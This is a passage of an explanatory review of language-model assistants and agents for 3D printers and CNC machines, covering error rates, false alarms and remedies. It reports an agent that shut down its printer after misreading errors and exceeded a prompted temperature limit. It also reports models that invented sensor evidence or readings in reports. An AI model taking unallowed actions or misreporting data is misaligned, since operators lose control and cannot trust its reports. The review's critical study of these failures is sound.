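The system also doesn't check the middle of the print. G-code files are so long that software first shortens them to the slicer's settings, the start-up commands, the first three layers and the last layer. If someone changed the flow of plastic halfway up the part, neither the extractor nor the judge would receive the altered lines. *LLM-ADAM* suggests that checking files before printing could catch deliberate tampering, but this version would miss the kind of hidden internal gap that Rossel and colleagues warn about, unless the gap was in one of those four layers.

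### Are its false alarms harmless?

Most of LLM-ADAM's mistakes are false alarms, in which it predicts warping or stringing for a file that prints well. The 40-file set used to choose the models contained eight files that print well. Of the six leading versions, the best ones recognized four of these as good, and the worst recognized none.

Eight files are too few for a reliable rate, but the full test suggests a similar result. An accuracy of 87.5% on 200 files means 25 errors. Even if all 25 were false alarms, the system would have cleared 15 of the 40 sound files, or 37.5%. In the smaller set, four of the best version's five errors were false alarms. If that proportion held in the full test, the system cleared 20 of the 40 sound files, or half, as in the smaller set.

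The researchers' test set made this look less of a problem than it would be in a workshop, because 80% of its files were bad. Suppose instead that 10 files in every 100 are bad, that the system catches all 10, and that it clears half of the rest. Half of the 90 sound files is 45, so there are 55 alarms in total and only 10 of them, about 18%, are real. The share depends heavily on how common bad files are:

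| Bad files in every 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 80 (as in the test) | 10 | 89% |

At least one in five prints failed in the studies that Jadhav and colleagues cite. Many failures come from a dirty bed, damp filament or a blocked nozzle, which don't show up in the G-code, so the share of files with bad settings is probably lower than the share of failed prints. On the other hand, some of the files with good settings in *LLM-ADAM* were intentionally puzzling, so the system might clear more than half of an ordinary workshop's files.

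The researchers defend the system's caution by arguing that a false alarm only leads to a review, while a missed defect can waste material and machine time. This is reasonable for an experienced operator. If each review takes five minutes, 55 alarms take a little over four and a half hours, and the operator avoids 10 failed prints that might each have lasted most of a day. Checking all 100 files by hand would take more than eight hours.

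The defence is weaker for the people the system is meant to help. *LLM-ADAM* describes its system as useful for people without manufacturing expertise, but a beginner who sees "likely warping" has no good way to tell whether it is true and may change settings that were fine. An experienced operator who finds that four out of five alarms are false may start dismissing them without looking, and so miss the bad files the system correctly flags.

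False alarms would also do more damage if software acted on them. The researchers propose a future version that corrects the settings or edits the G-code. Without a review, a false alarm could then turn a good file into a bad one. They do call reducing false alarms the most important improvement to make before anyone uses the system in practice.

### Looking up speeds and drill sizes

In June 2025, Hoang and colleagues published ARKNESS, a retrieval system they built for machine tools. It stores facts from machining documents in a knowledge graph, a network in which each link joins two things and is labeled with their relationship, such as "drill size 82 – has diameter – 0.0125 inches". ARKNESS also keeps the sentence each fact came from, so users can check the fact.

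GPT-4o built the graph from nine documents, processing one paragraph at a time. The graph contained 4,329 facts, 44% of them from a single beginner's guide to CNC machining. When a user asks a question, software converts the question and every stored fact into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the facts whose lists are most similar to the question's. It can then follow links from those facts to related ones. The model receives the best matches together with the question.

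The researchers tested seven models with four-option multiple-choice questions. On general questions about CNC machining, the models scored between 87% and 94% without help, and the graph made little difference. Questions that required a specific number were much harder. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 27% of them right, barely better than the 25% expected from random guessing, and GPT-4o got 67%.

With ten facts from the graph, three smaller models improved considerably on the numerical questions:

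| Model | Alone | With ten facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 63% |

According to the paper's abstract, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the graph matches GPT-4o. In this set-up, however, Llama with the graph was still behind GPT-4o without it, although following links to further facts generally helped with numerical questions. The graph also improved GPT-4o's score by about 12 points on average over ten runs.

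On questions without answer options, models that had given wildly different diameters for drill numbers 82, 84 and 89 gave the diameters in the chart when they had the graph. The paper also reports that answers to numerical questions scored up to 8.1 times higher on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording a model reproduces. This is poor evidence that the numbers are correct. A sentence that gives a drill's diameter as 0.125 inches instead of 0.0125 is wrong by a factor of ten but has almost the same wording as the right answer.

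The test was also easy for a system of this kind. According to the paper's method section, GPT-4o wrote the 155 benchmark questions from the same nine documents that went into the graph, although the abstract calls the questions "industry-curated". Every answer was therefore in the source material. In a workshop, a machinist could ask about an alloy or a coated cutter that none of the documents mention. And if a document contained a mistake, an answer that repeated it would have counted as correct.

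The researchers simulated missing information by randomly deleting facts from the graph and repeating the test with 25%, 50% and 75% of it left. Answers to general questions hardly got worse, while answers to numerical questions improved more as the graph became more complete. This makes sense because a model can often infer a general principle from related facts, but not a specific value such as the diameter of a number 84 drill.

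Retrieval can also make an answer look more certain than it should. With the graph, all seven models answered the question about drilling 4140 steel with "90 SFM", and GPT-4o no longer mentioned annealed steel or high-speed-steel drills. The paper presents this as a correction, but 90 SFM may well be too fast if the steel is hardened. The operator would have an exact figure from a real document and nothing to indicate that it might not apply.

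### What the manual leaves out

Retrieval works best for published values that depend on little else, such as drill sizes. It also works for recommended ranges, as long as the system finds the right manual. LLM-ADAM relies on a person to supply the manuals, which the researchers list as a limitation.

Designs differ in how they handle documents that contain no answer. LLM-ADAM's reference form allows an empty field. ARKNESS tells the model to use the retrieved facts "if there is any", so a model that receives nothing useful can fall back on its training and guess as before. Requiring a source for every number would make such guesses visible. Ordinary software could then check that the number appears in the cited sentence and reject it if not. This would stop a model from attributing an invented speed to a handbook, but it would not catch a speed that the handbook gives for a different kind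 of drill.

Adding more documents does not always help. GLLM's results were poorer with retrieval. A long manual may cover several versions of a machine, and a model can pick the wrong row of a table even when it has been given the right one.

Manuals also can't show which material is loaded in the machine. LLM-ADAM takes the name of the material as given. Suppose an operator selects PLA and sends a file with the nozzle at 210 °C and the bed at 60 °C, but the spool on the printer holds ABS. Every temperature is within the range for PLA, so the deviation table shows zeros. ABS generally needs a hotter nozzle and a much hotter bed, so the part will probably warp or come loose. Software could detect a mismatch between the plastic listed in the file and the one the operator selected. If both are PLA, only a sensor or a person who looks at the spool can find the mistake. Temperature limits in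 the printer's firmware would not help, because 60 °C is safe for any bed.

On a mill, the equivalent mistake is a cutter in the wrong slot of the tool magazine. When a mill cuts along a wall, the program keeps the centre of the tool half its diameter away from the finished surface, which is 5 mm for a 10 mm cutter. If the operator has loaded a 16 mm cutter instead, its edge reaches 8 mm from the centre and cuts 3 mm into the wall, even if the model took every speed and feed correctly from a handbook. Some machines can measure each tool before using it, which would reveal the error if the agent reads the measurement correctly.

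## What goes wrong when the model reads live machine data?

An agent that reads measurements from a machine can still report them wrongly. It may look up the wrong machine or hour, invent a value when the database returns nothing, or draw the wrong conclusion from correct data. The best-tested remedy is to have ordinary software calculate every number and use the model only to put the results into words. The report is then only as accurate as that software, which in one study did well on familiar cutting tools and badly on new ones.

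### From the question to the answer

Suppose an operator in Detroit asks an assistant, "What was the spindle load at 09:32?" Spindle load shows how hard the motor that turns the tool is working, usually as a percentage of its rated power. A sudden rise can mean that the tool is blunt or the cut is too deep. To find the reading, the language model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

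```
SELECT time_utc, spindle_load_pct
FROM readings
WHERE machine_id = 'MILL_03'
  AND time_utc >= '2026-12-03 14:32:00'
  AND time_utc <  '2026-12-03 14:33:00'
```

SELECT names the columns to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE sets the conditions each row must meet. Ordinary software runs the query and gives the matching rows to the model, which writes a sentence such as "The spindle load was 38%." An error can occur at any of these steps, and the sentence may look equally convincing whichever step went wrong.

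The question names neither the machine nor the date, so the model has to take both from the conversation or guess. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a related task, searching records of repair procedures for industrial equipment. The best model answered 8% of questions wrong when they were accurate and it had the right context, but more than half when they were inaccurate and it had no context.

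Next, the query may name the wrong machine. *G2CP* (2026), on agents for industrial maintenance, lists "retrieves wrong pump" as the expected failure for a simple question about a pump's rated pressure. A small difference in spelling can also make the query return nothing. In *TADI* (2026), which describes an agent for oil-drilling data, a well called "15/9-F-11 T2" appears in the database as "15_9_F_11_T2". The paper predicts that a model without specific instructions would search for the first form and find nothing, but it does not measure how often this happens.

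When the model reads the wrong column, the error can be hard to notice. If it is asked for spindle load but reads the load on the motor that moves the table, an answer of "38%" looks plausible. Reading spindle speed by mistake is easier to catch, because "3,000%" is an absurd value for a load.

Time zones can also cause errors. Many databases store times in UTC, which is five hours ahead of Detroit in December, so the query above correctly asks for 14:32. If the model copied 09:32 from the question, it would get the reading from 04:32 in Detroit, which would look normal if a night shift was running.

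A reading can also be old or averaged. Critical Manufacturing's *Democratizing Manufacturing Analytics*, a software vendor's description of its own product, describes one connection that supplies live events and another that uses data the system aggregates every five minutes. If the model sends a question about the present to the second connection, the answer may be several minutes out of date. Averaging can also hide a brief spike. If the load is 40% for five minutes except for ten seconds at 150%, the average is only about 44%.

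Sometimes a query for machine data returns no rows, perhaps because the network failed. The model should then report that there is no reading, but it may invent a plausible one. Other software can also create a false reading by replacing a missing value with zero, which makes a busy machine look idle.

Finally, the model may have the right data but misinterpret it. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), an agent had notes on using the highest values in a trend to find cable and sensor faults. A user asked it to add a second indicator to the notes and then look for such faults, but the agent used only the new indicator instead of both. Checking the numbers alone would not have revealed the error, because the agent had fetched the right data and run a valid calculation.

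### What 93.3% means in a workshop

Jeon and colleagues built ChatCNC to answer questions like the one about 09:32. According to Hoang and colleagues, it connects several language-model agents to live data from three-axis CNC machines, which move the tool along X, Y and Z. It answered 93.3% of complex queries correctly, including ones about tracking production. It failed when a question lacked context or it could not retrieve the information it needed from its database.

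At an error rate of 6.7%, 40 complex queries a shift would produce about 2.7 wrong answers. If errors occur at random, only about 6% of shifts would have none. The error rate may be lower for simple lookups. The percentage also doesn't show how large the test was, since one error in 15 questions would give the same result.

However, errors may not occur at random. In *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (2026), researchers asked an assistant nine questions about a manufacturing system, ten times each. It answered 84 of the 90 correctly (93.3%). Six of the questions had no errors, while one accounted for four of the six errors. The assistant got that question wrong 40% of the time, so someone who often asked questions like it would get more wrong answers than the average suggests.

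Requests that involve several steps are even harder. *Chat with MES* (2025) describes an assistant for software that manages factory production. In a simulated clothing factory, the assistant carried out 80% of 55 requests correctly. Having a model rewrite each request first improved the result by 9.1 percentage points, or five requests.

### Reading the lathe's control screen

Some machines have no convenient data connection, so a model may have to read the screen instead. In their December 2025 study of 16 lathe programs, Hashem Pour and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 read three indicator lights in the accompanying screenshots from a 15L Slant-PRO lathe. One light shows whether the collet, a sleeve that grips the workpiece, is clamped. The other two show whether the machine has found its reference position along the X and Z axes, which it needs to locate the tool.

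The model then had to decide whether the machine was ready for the program. Under the rules, a command to start the spindle requires a clamped collet, and a movement along X or Z requires a reference position for that axis. The researchers tried the task with and without seven worked examples, and with and without an enlarged view of the indicators. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16.

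| Question for GPT-4.1 | No examples | No examples, enlarged view | Seven examples | Seven examples, enlarged view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the workpiece clamped? | 11 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Is X referenced? | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Is Z referenced? | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Does the program suit the machine's state? | 11 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The examples helped with the two reference lights, but correct clamp readings fell from 11 to 5 out of 16, which is worse than chance. Answering "clamped" every time would have scored 9. Hashem Pour and colleagues suggest that the examples may not have helped with the clamp light because it differs in size and appearance. With 16 screenshots, a difference of one or two answers means little, but this drop is large enough to take seriously.

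The type of error matters more than the number of errors. If the model reports a clamped workpiece as loose, the operator loses a moment, but if it reports a loose one as clamped, the workpiece could fly out of the lathe. The published scores do not separate these two errors. The prompt instructed GPT-4.1 to treat any dark or unclear light as off, which should favour the safer error.

Newer models may read the screen much better than GPT-4.1, but the lathe's software must already have the clamp's state to draw the light. If another program can read that value directly, having a model read it from a picture only adds a chance of error. The rules about spindle and axis commands are also easy to write as ordinary code.

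### Assistants that diagnose and repair

*Intelligent Fault Diagnosis for CNC Through the Integration of Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that explains faults on machines with controllers from Huazhong CNC, a Chinese manufacturer. The researchers drew on about 500 fault cases and 5,000 work orders to build its knowledge graph, which has 1,549 items, such as alarms, symptoms, causes and repairs. The assistant also uses readings from the ten seconds before an alarm, including temperature, vibration and current. A separate classifier, rather than the language model, interprets these readings and identifies the part of the machine that is probably at fault.

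Experienced engineers scored the assistant's answers on 41 common faults. After several rounds of additions to the graph, the assistant scored higher than an engineer with two years' experience. This is encouraging, but the overall score does not show whether the remaining errors came from the readings, the graph or the model's wording. The test also did not cover rare faults, which are the ones a workshop most needs help with.

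The way the system learns could also reinforce mistakes. When a user gives no feedback on an answer, the software raises the priority of the path through the graph that led to it. But the user may have given no feedback because the answer was wrong and they called an engineer instead. In Liu and colleagues' system, a language model and then human experts review the feedback that users send, which helps with false corrections but doesn't help when users send no feedback.

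In *LLM-based multi-agent system for autonomous maintenance process of machine tools*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further and let an agent operate the control screen. One agent asks the user about the problem, and another finds the relevant instructions in the manual and breaks them into single steps. A third finds each button in a screenshot and clicks it, while a supervisor decides which agent acts next. A local Qwen3 model handles most of these tasks, and a cloud model that the paper calls GPT-4.0 locates the buttons.

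The researchers tested the system on an alarm they had created, with its own manual entry. The alarm appeared when someone tried to run a program without registering one first, and the remedy was to register one. The system produced the right sequence of steps 76.6% of the time but found the right screen coordinates only 23.3% of the time. It did clear the alarm in the example the paper describes.

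Park and colleagues conclude that the system can "reliably interpret tasks and interact with HMI elements" (the buttons and fields on the control screen), but a success rate of 23.3% does not support the claim about interaction. A misplaced click may do nothing, or it may press a different button. The researchers acknowledge that the system still needs safeguards to block hazardous actions.

### How a tool-wear report goes wrong

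The most detailed measurements of these errors come from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*. Their system estimates how worn a milling cutter is and writes a report for the operator. A small neural network analyses vibration from the last seven cuts and classifies the wear as early, normal or severe. Other software calculates which measurements influenced the result and whether they are rising or falling. The language model never receives the raw vibration data.

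The researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash write 552 reports under each of three conditions. In the first, the model received only the wear class and the classifier's confidence, with a one-sentence prompt. A checking script could read 349 of these reports, and 228 of those (65%) contained claims about vibration measurements or trends that the model had never received. As in the empty-result problem, the model lacked the evidence for an explanation and made up that evidence.

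In the second condition, the model received all the evidence but still had only a minimal prompt. Of the 552 reports, 126 passed the check on their numbers. This check was stricter than in the first condition because it covered about 20 values per report instead of two. None of the reports included the recommended action, which the prompt had not asked for.

In the third condition, a detailed prompt specified the report's structure and supplied the meaning of each number, such as "rising" or "supports the classification". The results were much better, with 550 of 552 reports fully faithful to the evidence. The script could not read the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 543 fully faithful reports and Qwen3.8-Max produced 551. Most of their failures were timeouts, and only one report contained a wrong number. Because the third condition changed several things at once, it is unclear from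 this test which change helped most.

A report that faithfully relays the classifier's output can still be wrong about the tool. The classifier scored about 98% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, but its test cuts came from the same three cutters as its training data. When the researchers trained it on two cutters and tested it on the third, the average score fell to 55.9%. They suspect that slow sensor drift made some vibration measurements partly track how long a cutter had been in use. The lower score is more relevant to a workshop, where every replacement cutter is new to the classifier.

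To catch such errors, the system flags a prediction for human review if the classifier's confidence is below 85% or a second classifier disagrees. In 920 predictions on the familiar cutters, it flagged 9 of the 10 errors and 31 correct results. An operator would therefore make 40 checks to find nine errors, which seems reasonable. On a second dataset, from NASA, it flagged 24 of 25 errors. Chen and colleagues do not report how well it works on a cutter that neither classifier has seen, where both could be wrong with high confidence.

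They also tested whether the language model was worth using instead of a fixed template. Three engineers with over ten years' experience rated 100 of its reports against two templates. The model's reports averaged 4.03 out of 5 for how clearly they indicated what to do, compared with 3.12 for a basic template and 3.82 for a better one. Across all the ratings, the better template achieved 59–77% of the model's improvement over the basic one. It also took under a hundredth of a second, compared with ten seconds for the model, and could not invent a trend.

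### Which remedies work?

The remedies catch different errors, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, time and unit beside every value | Wrong machine or time zone, old readings, mixed units | A wrong conclusion from the right data | No direct test in these studies |
| Refusal when the result is empty | Invented readings | Readings from the wrong machine or hour | Pulse and colleagues include it but did not test it separately |
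| Showing the query | Wrong machine, column or time | Anything the operator does not check | A mining system links to its steps; no test of whether users notice errors |
| Second reading | Errors that differ between readings | Errors both readings share | Chen and colleagues' flag caught 9 of 10 errors |
| Ordinary software supplies all values and actions | Invented and miscopied values | Errors in that software | 550 of 552 reports faithful in Chen and colleagues' test |

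Labelling every value takes little work and would make several of the errors in the 09:32 example visible. "Spindle load 38%" becomes "MILL_03, spindle load 38%, 3 December, 04:32 Detroit time", and the operator can see that the hour is wrong. Ordinary software should copy these labels from the database, because a model that writes them could invent them too.

Refusal also works best when software outside the model handles it. If a query returns no rows, the software can display "no reading found" without the model generating any text. *FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a standard reply when its search finds nothing relevant. The system was tested with 30 questions drawn from manuals for a factory vehicle and its planning software. The manuals contained the answers, so the test did not show how well the refusal works. "No reading found" can also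 mislead if the query returned nothing because the machine name was misspelled.

In some tasks, a model that refuses too readily would withhold useful answers. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* found that accuracy dropped quickly when the records lacked the right procedure, but that the model could often adapt a very similar one, which may help an engineer with a repair. A missing sensor reading can't be filled in this way, because the load at 09:32 can't be worked out from the load at 09:31.

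When a system shows its query, the reader has to check it. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a system that links each answer to a complete record of the steps behind it. The record helps engineers investigate mistakes, but few machine operators read SQL. A one-line plain-language summary, generated from the query by ordinary software, would probably be more useful to them during a shift.

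Asking the model the same question twice is less useful if it tends to repeat its errors. In the virtual-commissioning test, the assistant answered the hardest question correctly six times out of ten. If its errors were independent, two answers would both be wrong 16% of the time, and they might disagree, which would reveal a problem. But a model that misinterprets a column name may make the same mistake every time. Comparing its answer with a different sensor's reading or the machine's own display gives better protection.

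*A Semantic Evaluation Approach for Improving the Reliability of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes another check, in which software compares the meaning of the model's sentences with the machine's observations and labels contradictions. The researchers tested it on sentences they constructed, not on live data. It may catch the sentence "the tool is fine" when there is a wear alarm, but, like the wording score in the ARKNESS test, it may miss a wrong number, such as 38% in place of 83%.

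### When a wrong reading triggers an action

If an assistant only answers questions, reporting the wrong spindle load causes harm only if it misleads a person. That person may notice that the cut sounds rough or check the machine's display. If they miss the error, a worn cutter may stay in place until it ruins the part or damages the spindle.

The same error is more serious if software acts on the answer. An agent that reads the load once a minute, and slows the machine when the load is too high, would take 480 readings in an eight-hour shift. At ChatCNC's error rate, about 32 of them would be wrong. Simple repeated readings should be more reliable than complex questions, but nobody would be checking each one. A false high reading would waste time, and a false low one would let the machine carry on when it should slow down.

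Several of these systems are already close to this boundary. Park and colleagues' agent clicks buttons itself. Liu and colleagues' system lets a user send suspect settings to the machine, whose controller can then check and change them. *Integrated LLM-Powered Framework for Real-Time Monitoring in Machining* (Hadi, Alwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a smartphone-based tool-condition detector connected to AI agents that support maintenance.

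Chen and colleagues' design keeps the language model out of the decision. Fixed rules turn the classifier's result into one of three instructions: continue, replace the tool, or check it now. The model reports the instruction but cannot change it, even if it invents an explanation. The classifier can still be wrong, and if it confidently passed an unfamiliar cutter that needed replacing, the instruction would be "continue".

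An assistant that only answers questions should also have read-only access to the database, because SQL can change or delete records as well as read them. A badly written query could still return the wrong number, but it couldn't overwrite the tool measurements that the next job depends on.

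## What happens when an agent adjusts a print while it runs?

An agent can fix a print that starts with bad settings. The best-documented system, LLM-3D Print, did this with GPT-4o, and the parts it corrected were stronger than the same parts printed without correction. It also changed a height setting that was already right, reported warping where an expert saw none, and in early tests shut the printer down because it misread error messages. It needs up to 45 seconds per layer, which is acceptable for a printer but too slow for a mill. In newer systems from the same university, the model mostly works between builds, when a person has time to review its choices.

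### One layer, step by step

Jadhav and colleagues posted LLM-3D Print in 2024, then revised it and published a journal version in 2025. Earlier camera systems used neural networks trained for one narrow job. One needed more than 120,000 labelled images to distinguish between good quality, too little plastic and too much plastic. LLM-3D Print uses GPT-4o without extra training, so in principle a workshop could set it up on a new printer without first collecting many failed prints.

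The main test machine was a Creality Ender 5 Plus, a consumer filament printer, with two cameras on its frame. The researchers replaced its firmware with Klipper, open-source software that moves most of the controller's work to an ordinary computer. A companion program called Moonraker accepts requests from other software, so an agent can read and change settings in the middle of a print. The system repeats these steps after each layer:

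1. The printer pauses and moves the nozzle out of the way. The cameras photograph the print from above and from the front.
2. GPT-4o receives the photographs, a description of the part and the pictures of the previous layer. It describes the print, names the likely defects, judges whether the last correction worked and rates the print out of 10.
3. If there is a problem, a supervising agent calls a planner, which decides what information would help to identify the cause, such as the nozzle temperature or the flow of plastic.
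4. An executor, another agent, requests those readings from the printer.
5. A second planner uses the readings to write a list of changes, such as reducing the speed to 75%.
6. Another executor sends the command for each change and reads the printer's reply. If a command fails, it tries a different one.
7. The supervisor checks the new values and resumes the print.

The agent has no access to the slicer or the G-code file, so it can only scale or offset the values in the file. If the file sets a speed of 170 mm a second, a speed factor of 75% reduces it to 127.5.

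### Why the agent shut down its own printer

In early tests, the researchers gave the agent the firmware's full documentation so that it could look up any command. The text was too long for GPT-4o, which could take in 128,000 tokens (roughly 96,000 English words) at a time. The documentation also included commands that stop the machine. When errors persisted, the agent sometimes took them for a critical failure and shut the printer down.

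The design of step 6 may help to explain this. An executor that keeps trying until it succeeds can collect repeated error messages for a trivial reason, such as a command that this printer does not support. The record then looks like that of a machine that has stopped responding, which it would be sensible to shut down. The published prompt also encourages a rather loose search, because it tells an executor that cannot find the right command to "try semantically similar words".

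An unnecessary shutdown on a filament printer is a fairly mild accident. The heaters and motors switch off and nobody gets hurt, but the part is usually ruined because the plastic cools and the printer loses its record of the nozzle's exact position. A badly chosen stop can do more harm on other machines. If an agent stopped a mill's spindle but left the feed running, the machine would push a stationary cutter into the metal.

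Jadhav and colleagues replaced the documentation with a short allowlist that leaves out shutdown, restart and anything that permanently changes the firmware. *LLM Agents Step Into The 3D Printer Control Loop* (2026), an article on the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo, calls this an important lesson for anyone tempted to "just give the model everything".

The agent now also cannot shut down a printer that really is overheating, so shutdown depends on the firmware's temperature protection and anyone nearby. This seems a reasonable trade, since an agent that checks the machine once per layer would probably react too late to a runaway heater.

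The researchers guarded less firmly against overheating the nozzle. The solution planner's prompt tells it not to raise the nozzle above 205 °C, but in a test with TPU, a flexible plastic, the agent raised it to 220 °C. That test may have used a different prompt, and 220 °C is an ordinary temperature for TPU. But the published design describes no separate check on the temperature, so apart from any maximum in the firmware, the limit depends on the model following its prompt.

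### How well did GPT-4o judge the print?

In the main tests, the researchers printed a wrench and a set of raised letters in PLA. They used normal settings for the first layer, then cut the flow of plastic by 25% and set the speed to 170 mm a second. They later showed 14 engineers prints that the agent had worked on and asked them to identify the defects.

Wevolver's *AI saves 3D prints in real time* (2026), a republished university news article, calls these people "14 additive manufacturing experts". But Jadhav and colleagues report that they included graduate students and ranged in experience from basic exposure to advanced expertise.

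The researchers scored GPT-4o by the share of engineers who saw the same defect in the same layer:

```
for each defect in each layer:
    share = engineers who reported it / all engineers
    if the model reported it too:    add share to agreement
    if the model did not report it:  add share to disagreement
```

If 7 of the 14 engineers see a blob, a lump of excess plastic, the share is 0.5. That share counts as agreement if GPT-4o also reports a blob and as disagreement if it doesn't. If GPT-4o reports warping that no engineer sees, the share is zero, so neither agreement nor disagreement changes. False alarms therefore don't count against a model, and one that reported every possible defect in every layer would have no disagreement.

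On this measure, GPT-4o reached 77% agreement on stringing (fine hairs of plastic), 20% on too little plastic and 7% on too much. Disagreement was highest for blobs, at up to 20%.

The revised version of the paper adds a better test, which compares GPT-4o's diagnosis of each layer with an expert's. Both listed defects for 17 layers. GPT-4o reported stringing and a problem with the flow of plastic in all 17, and the expert reported each of these in 16. A program without a camera could have achieved the same high agreement by always reporting these two defects.

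The defects that varied more between layers are more informative. GPT-4o reported warping in 11 of the 17 layers, but the expert agreed in only three of them. The expert marked blobs in five layers, and GPT-4o found them in two of those. Jadhav and colleagues explain that in other layers it attributed similar marks to stringing. This confusion matters because a hardened blob can catch the nozzle on its next pass and knock the part loose, whereas the fine hairs left by stringing usually only spoil the surface.

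The researchers compressed the photographs to fit GPT-4o's input limit, which may have removed some detail. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model given full-size photographs would probably do better.

They also report that GPT-4o sometimes outperformed people, because it detected layers separating in two places before the expert did. That may be true, but GPT-4o reported separation or poor adhesion in 10 of the 17 layers and the expert in only six, and a model that reports problems that often will sometimes be early by chance.

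An agent that changes settings during a print cannot fix some defects. Fabbaloo points out that ringing, a pattern of ripples on the surface, usually comes from the printer's hardware, and that cracks often appear only after the part has cooled. By then it is too late for the agent to prevent them by changing the settings.

### Corrections that caused trouble

In LLM-3D Print, a false alarm leads straight to a change in the settings, and some of the changes were unnecessary.

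The clearest example is nozzle height. The bed was correctly calibrated, but the agent kept adjusting the Z-offset, which the firmware adds to every height in the file. If the height was already right, a change could only make it worse, though Jadhav and colleagues present the adjustments as fine-tuning for a smoother surface. Lowering the nozzle by 0.1 mm on a 0.35 mm layer leaves about 29% less room for the same amount of plastic. The excess squeezes out sideways, and the next photograph shows a new defect for the agent to correct.

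The prompts may encourage this tinkering. They set a target rating of 10 out of 10, and GPT-4o itself gives the rating, so the planners are still expected to make changes when a good enough print earns an 8. A simple remedy would be to change the settings only when the same defect shows up in two or three layers in a row. That would filter out some of the false warping reports but slow the response to real faults.

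At layer 10 of the wrench, the researchers created a real height error by physically obstructing the Z axis, so that the nozzle was no longer where the firmware's record placed it. They did this by hand because the agent could have found a software change in the command history. GPT-4o noticed the fault and "persistently attempted to correct it", which is an achievement for a general-purpose model with two cameras, but that wording doesn't establish whether it succeeded. To correct the offset, the agent would have to know how far the nozzle was out of place, and it could only roughly estimate a fraction of a millimetre from a photograph.

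The image prompt also includes the statements that the bed is perfectly level and that no layer has shifted, which presumably reduce false diagnoses in the laboratory. If another workshop copied the prompt and its printer had a tilted bed, the agent would look elsewhere for the cause of any defects, perhaps in the flow or the temperature, and change settings that were fine.

The monitoring also caused stringing. Each time the system paused to take pictures, plastic oozed from the idle hot nozzle and left strings when the nozzle moved away. The agent adjusted the retraction, which pulls the filament back before a move. This reduced the stringing somewhat but did not eliminate it, because the pauses continued and the flow and temperature also contributed. The agent could not change how often the system paused.

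The researchers reduced the mess by printing a cylinder 20 mm wide next to the wrench. After each pause, the nozzle printed the cylinder's layer first, so the oozed plastic went onto the cylinder instead of the wrench. GPT-4o's best agreement score, 77%, was for stringing, a defect that the system had partly caused.

### Five times stronger than what?

In the photographs of the wrench, the corrected print has cleaner edges and a more even surface than the uncorrected one, which gets steadily worse as it grows. But both prints had the same 25% cut in plastic, and nobody adjusted the uncorrected one. Raising the flow to 133% would have cancelled the cut, since 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. An experienced operator who saw gaps in the first few layers would probably have done that, or restarted the print with better settings. The comparison therefore shows that the agent can recover from bad settings,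 but not that it can do better than a skilled operator.

The journal version adds a mechanical test, in which the researchers crushed printed parts and measured the peak load, the greatest force a part withstood. Wevolver reports a 5.06-fold increase for parts printed with the agent. Fabbaloo gives the results for each shape:

| Shape | Peak load with the agent, compared with no agent |
|---|---|
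| Square structure | about 5 times |
| Auxetic structure (shrinks sideways when squeezed) | 2.5 times |
| Hexagonal cell | 1.6 times |
| Hemisphere | 1.3 times |

The widely quoted figure is therefore the best result from four shapes, two of which gained 60% or less. The starting point was also poor. The researchers had fitted a 1 mm nozzle, much wider than usual, and the printer came with no ready-made settings for it. A third set of parts, printed with settings chosen by an experienced operator, would be a useful comparison. A fourth set, printed with simple software that raised the flow whenever a camera detected gaps, would show how much of the gain depends on a language model.

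A smaller test on single layers has a similar weakness. The agent printed a 100 mm square in four segments and could change the settings after each one. The researchers measured the share of the square that plastic covered in the photograph:

```
occupancy = pixels covered by plastic / all pixels in the intended area
```

Coverage rose from segment to segment in both PLA and TPU. This is good evidence that the agent filled gaps, but a layer with too much plastic would score the same as a good one, because both cover the whole area.

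The result still has some value. Beginners often print with poor settings, and GPT-4o found changes in the right direction for two plastics without any training on printer faults. An imperfect correction may well be better than leaving an unattended print to get worse for hours.

### Why 15 seconds is too long for a mill

Jadhav and colleagues report that each layer takes the agent 15 to 45 seconds, depending on how complicated the fault is and how quickly it finds the right command. For a part with 200 layers:

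```
200 × 15 s = 3,000 s = 50 minutes
200 × 45 s = 9,000 s = 150 minutes
```

Checking every layer would add 8% to 25% to a ten-hour print. The researchers suggest checking less often. Checking every fifth layer would cut the extra time to between 10 and 30 minutes, and fewer pauses should also reduce stringing. However, a fault could then spoil up to five layers before the agent could see it.

Printers and some larger machines can wait for an agent's answer because they build slowly and can stop between layers. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Adaptive 3D Concrete Printing* (Di Marco and Cheung, 2025) proposes using models that process several kinds of data to adjust concrete printing as conditions change, though the work used simulated sensors.

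A collision on a mill leaves much less time to react. A tool making a rapid move at 20 metres a minute covers 333 mm a second. In 15 seconds it would cover 5 metres, further than most workshop mills can travel. To stop the tool within 1 mm of the first sign of trouble, a system would have to detect the problem, decide what to do and halt the machine in 3 milliseconds.

Faster models would not help much. A 2026 agent described below typically takes 9.5 seconds to answer a question, and at that speed the machine travels 3.2 metres in that time. Even if the reply took only a tenth of a second, the machine would travel 33 mm before it arrived, which is too late. The crash therefore has to be prevented by the controller or by a check of the program before the machine starts.

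Language models are better suited to slower faults on machine tools, such as tool wear. Chen and colleagues' system takes ten seconds to write a report on tool wear, but this delay does no harm because a cutter wears down over many cuts.

### Tuning a powder printer between builds

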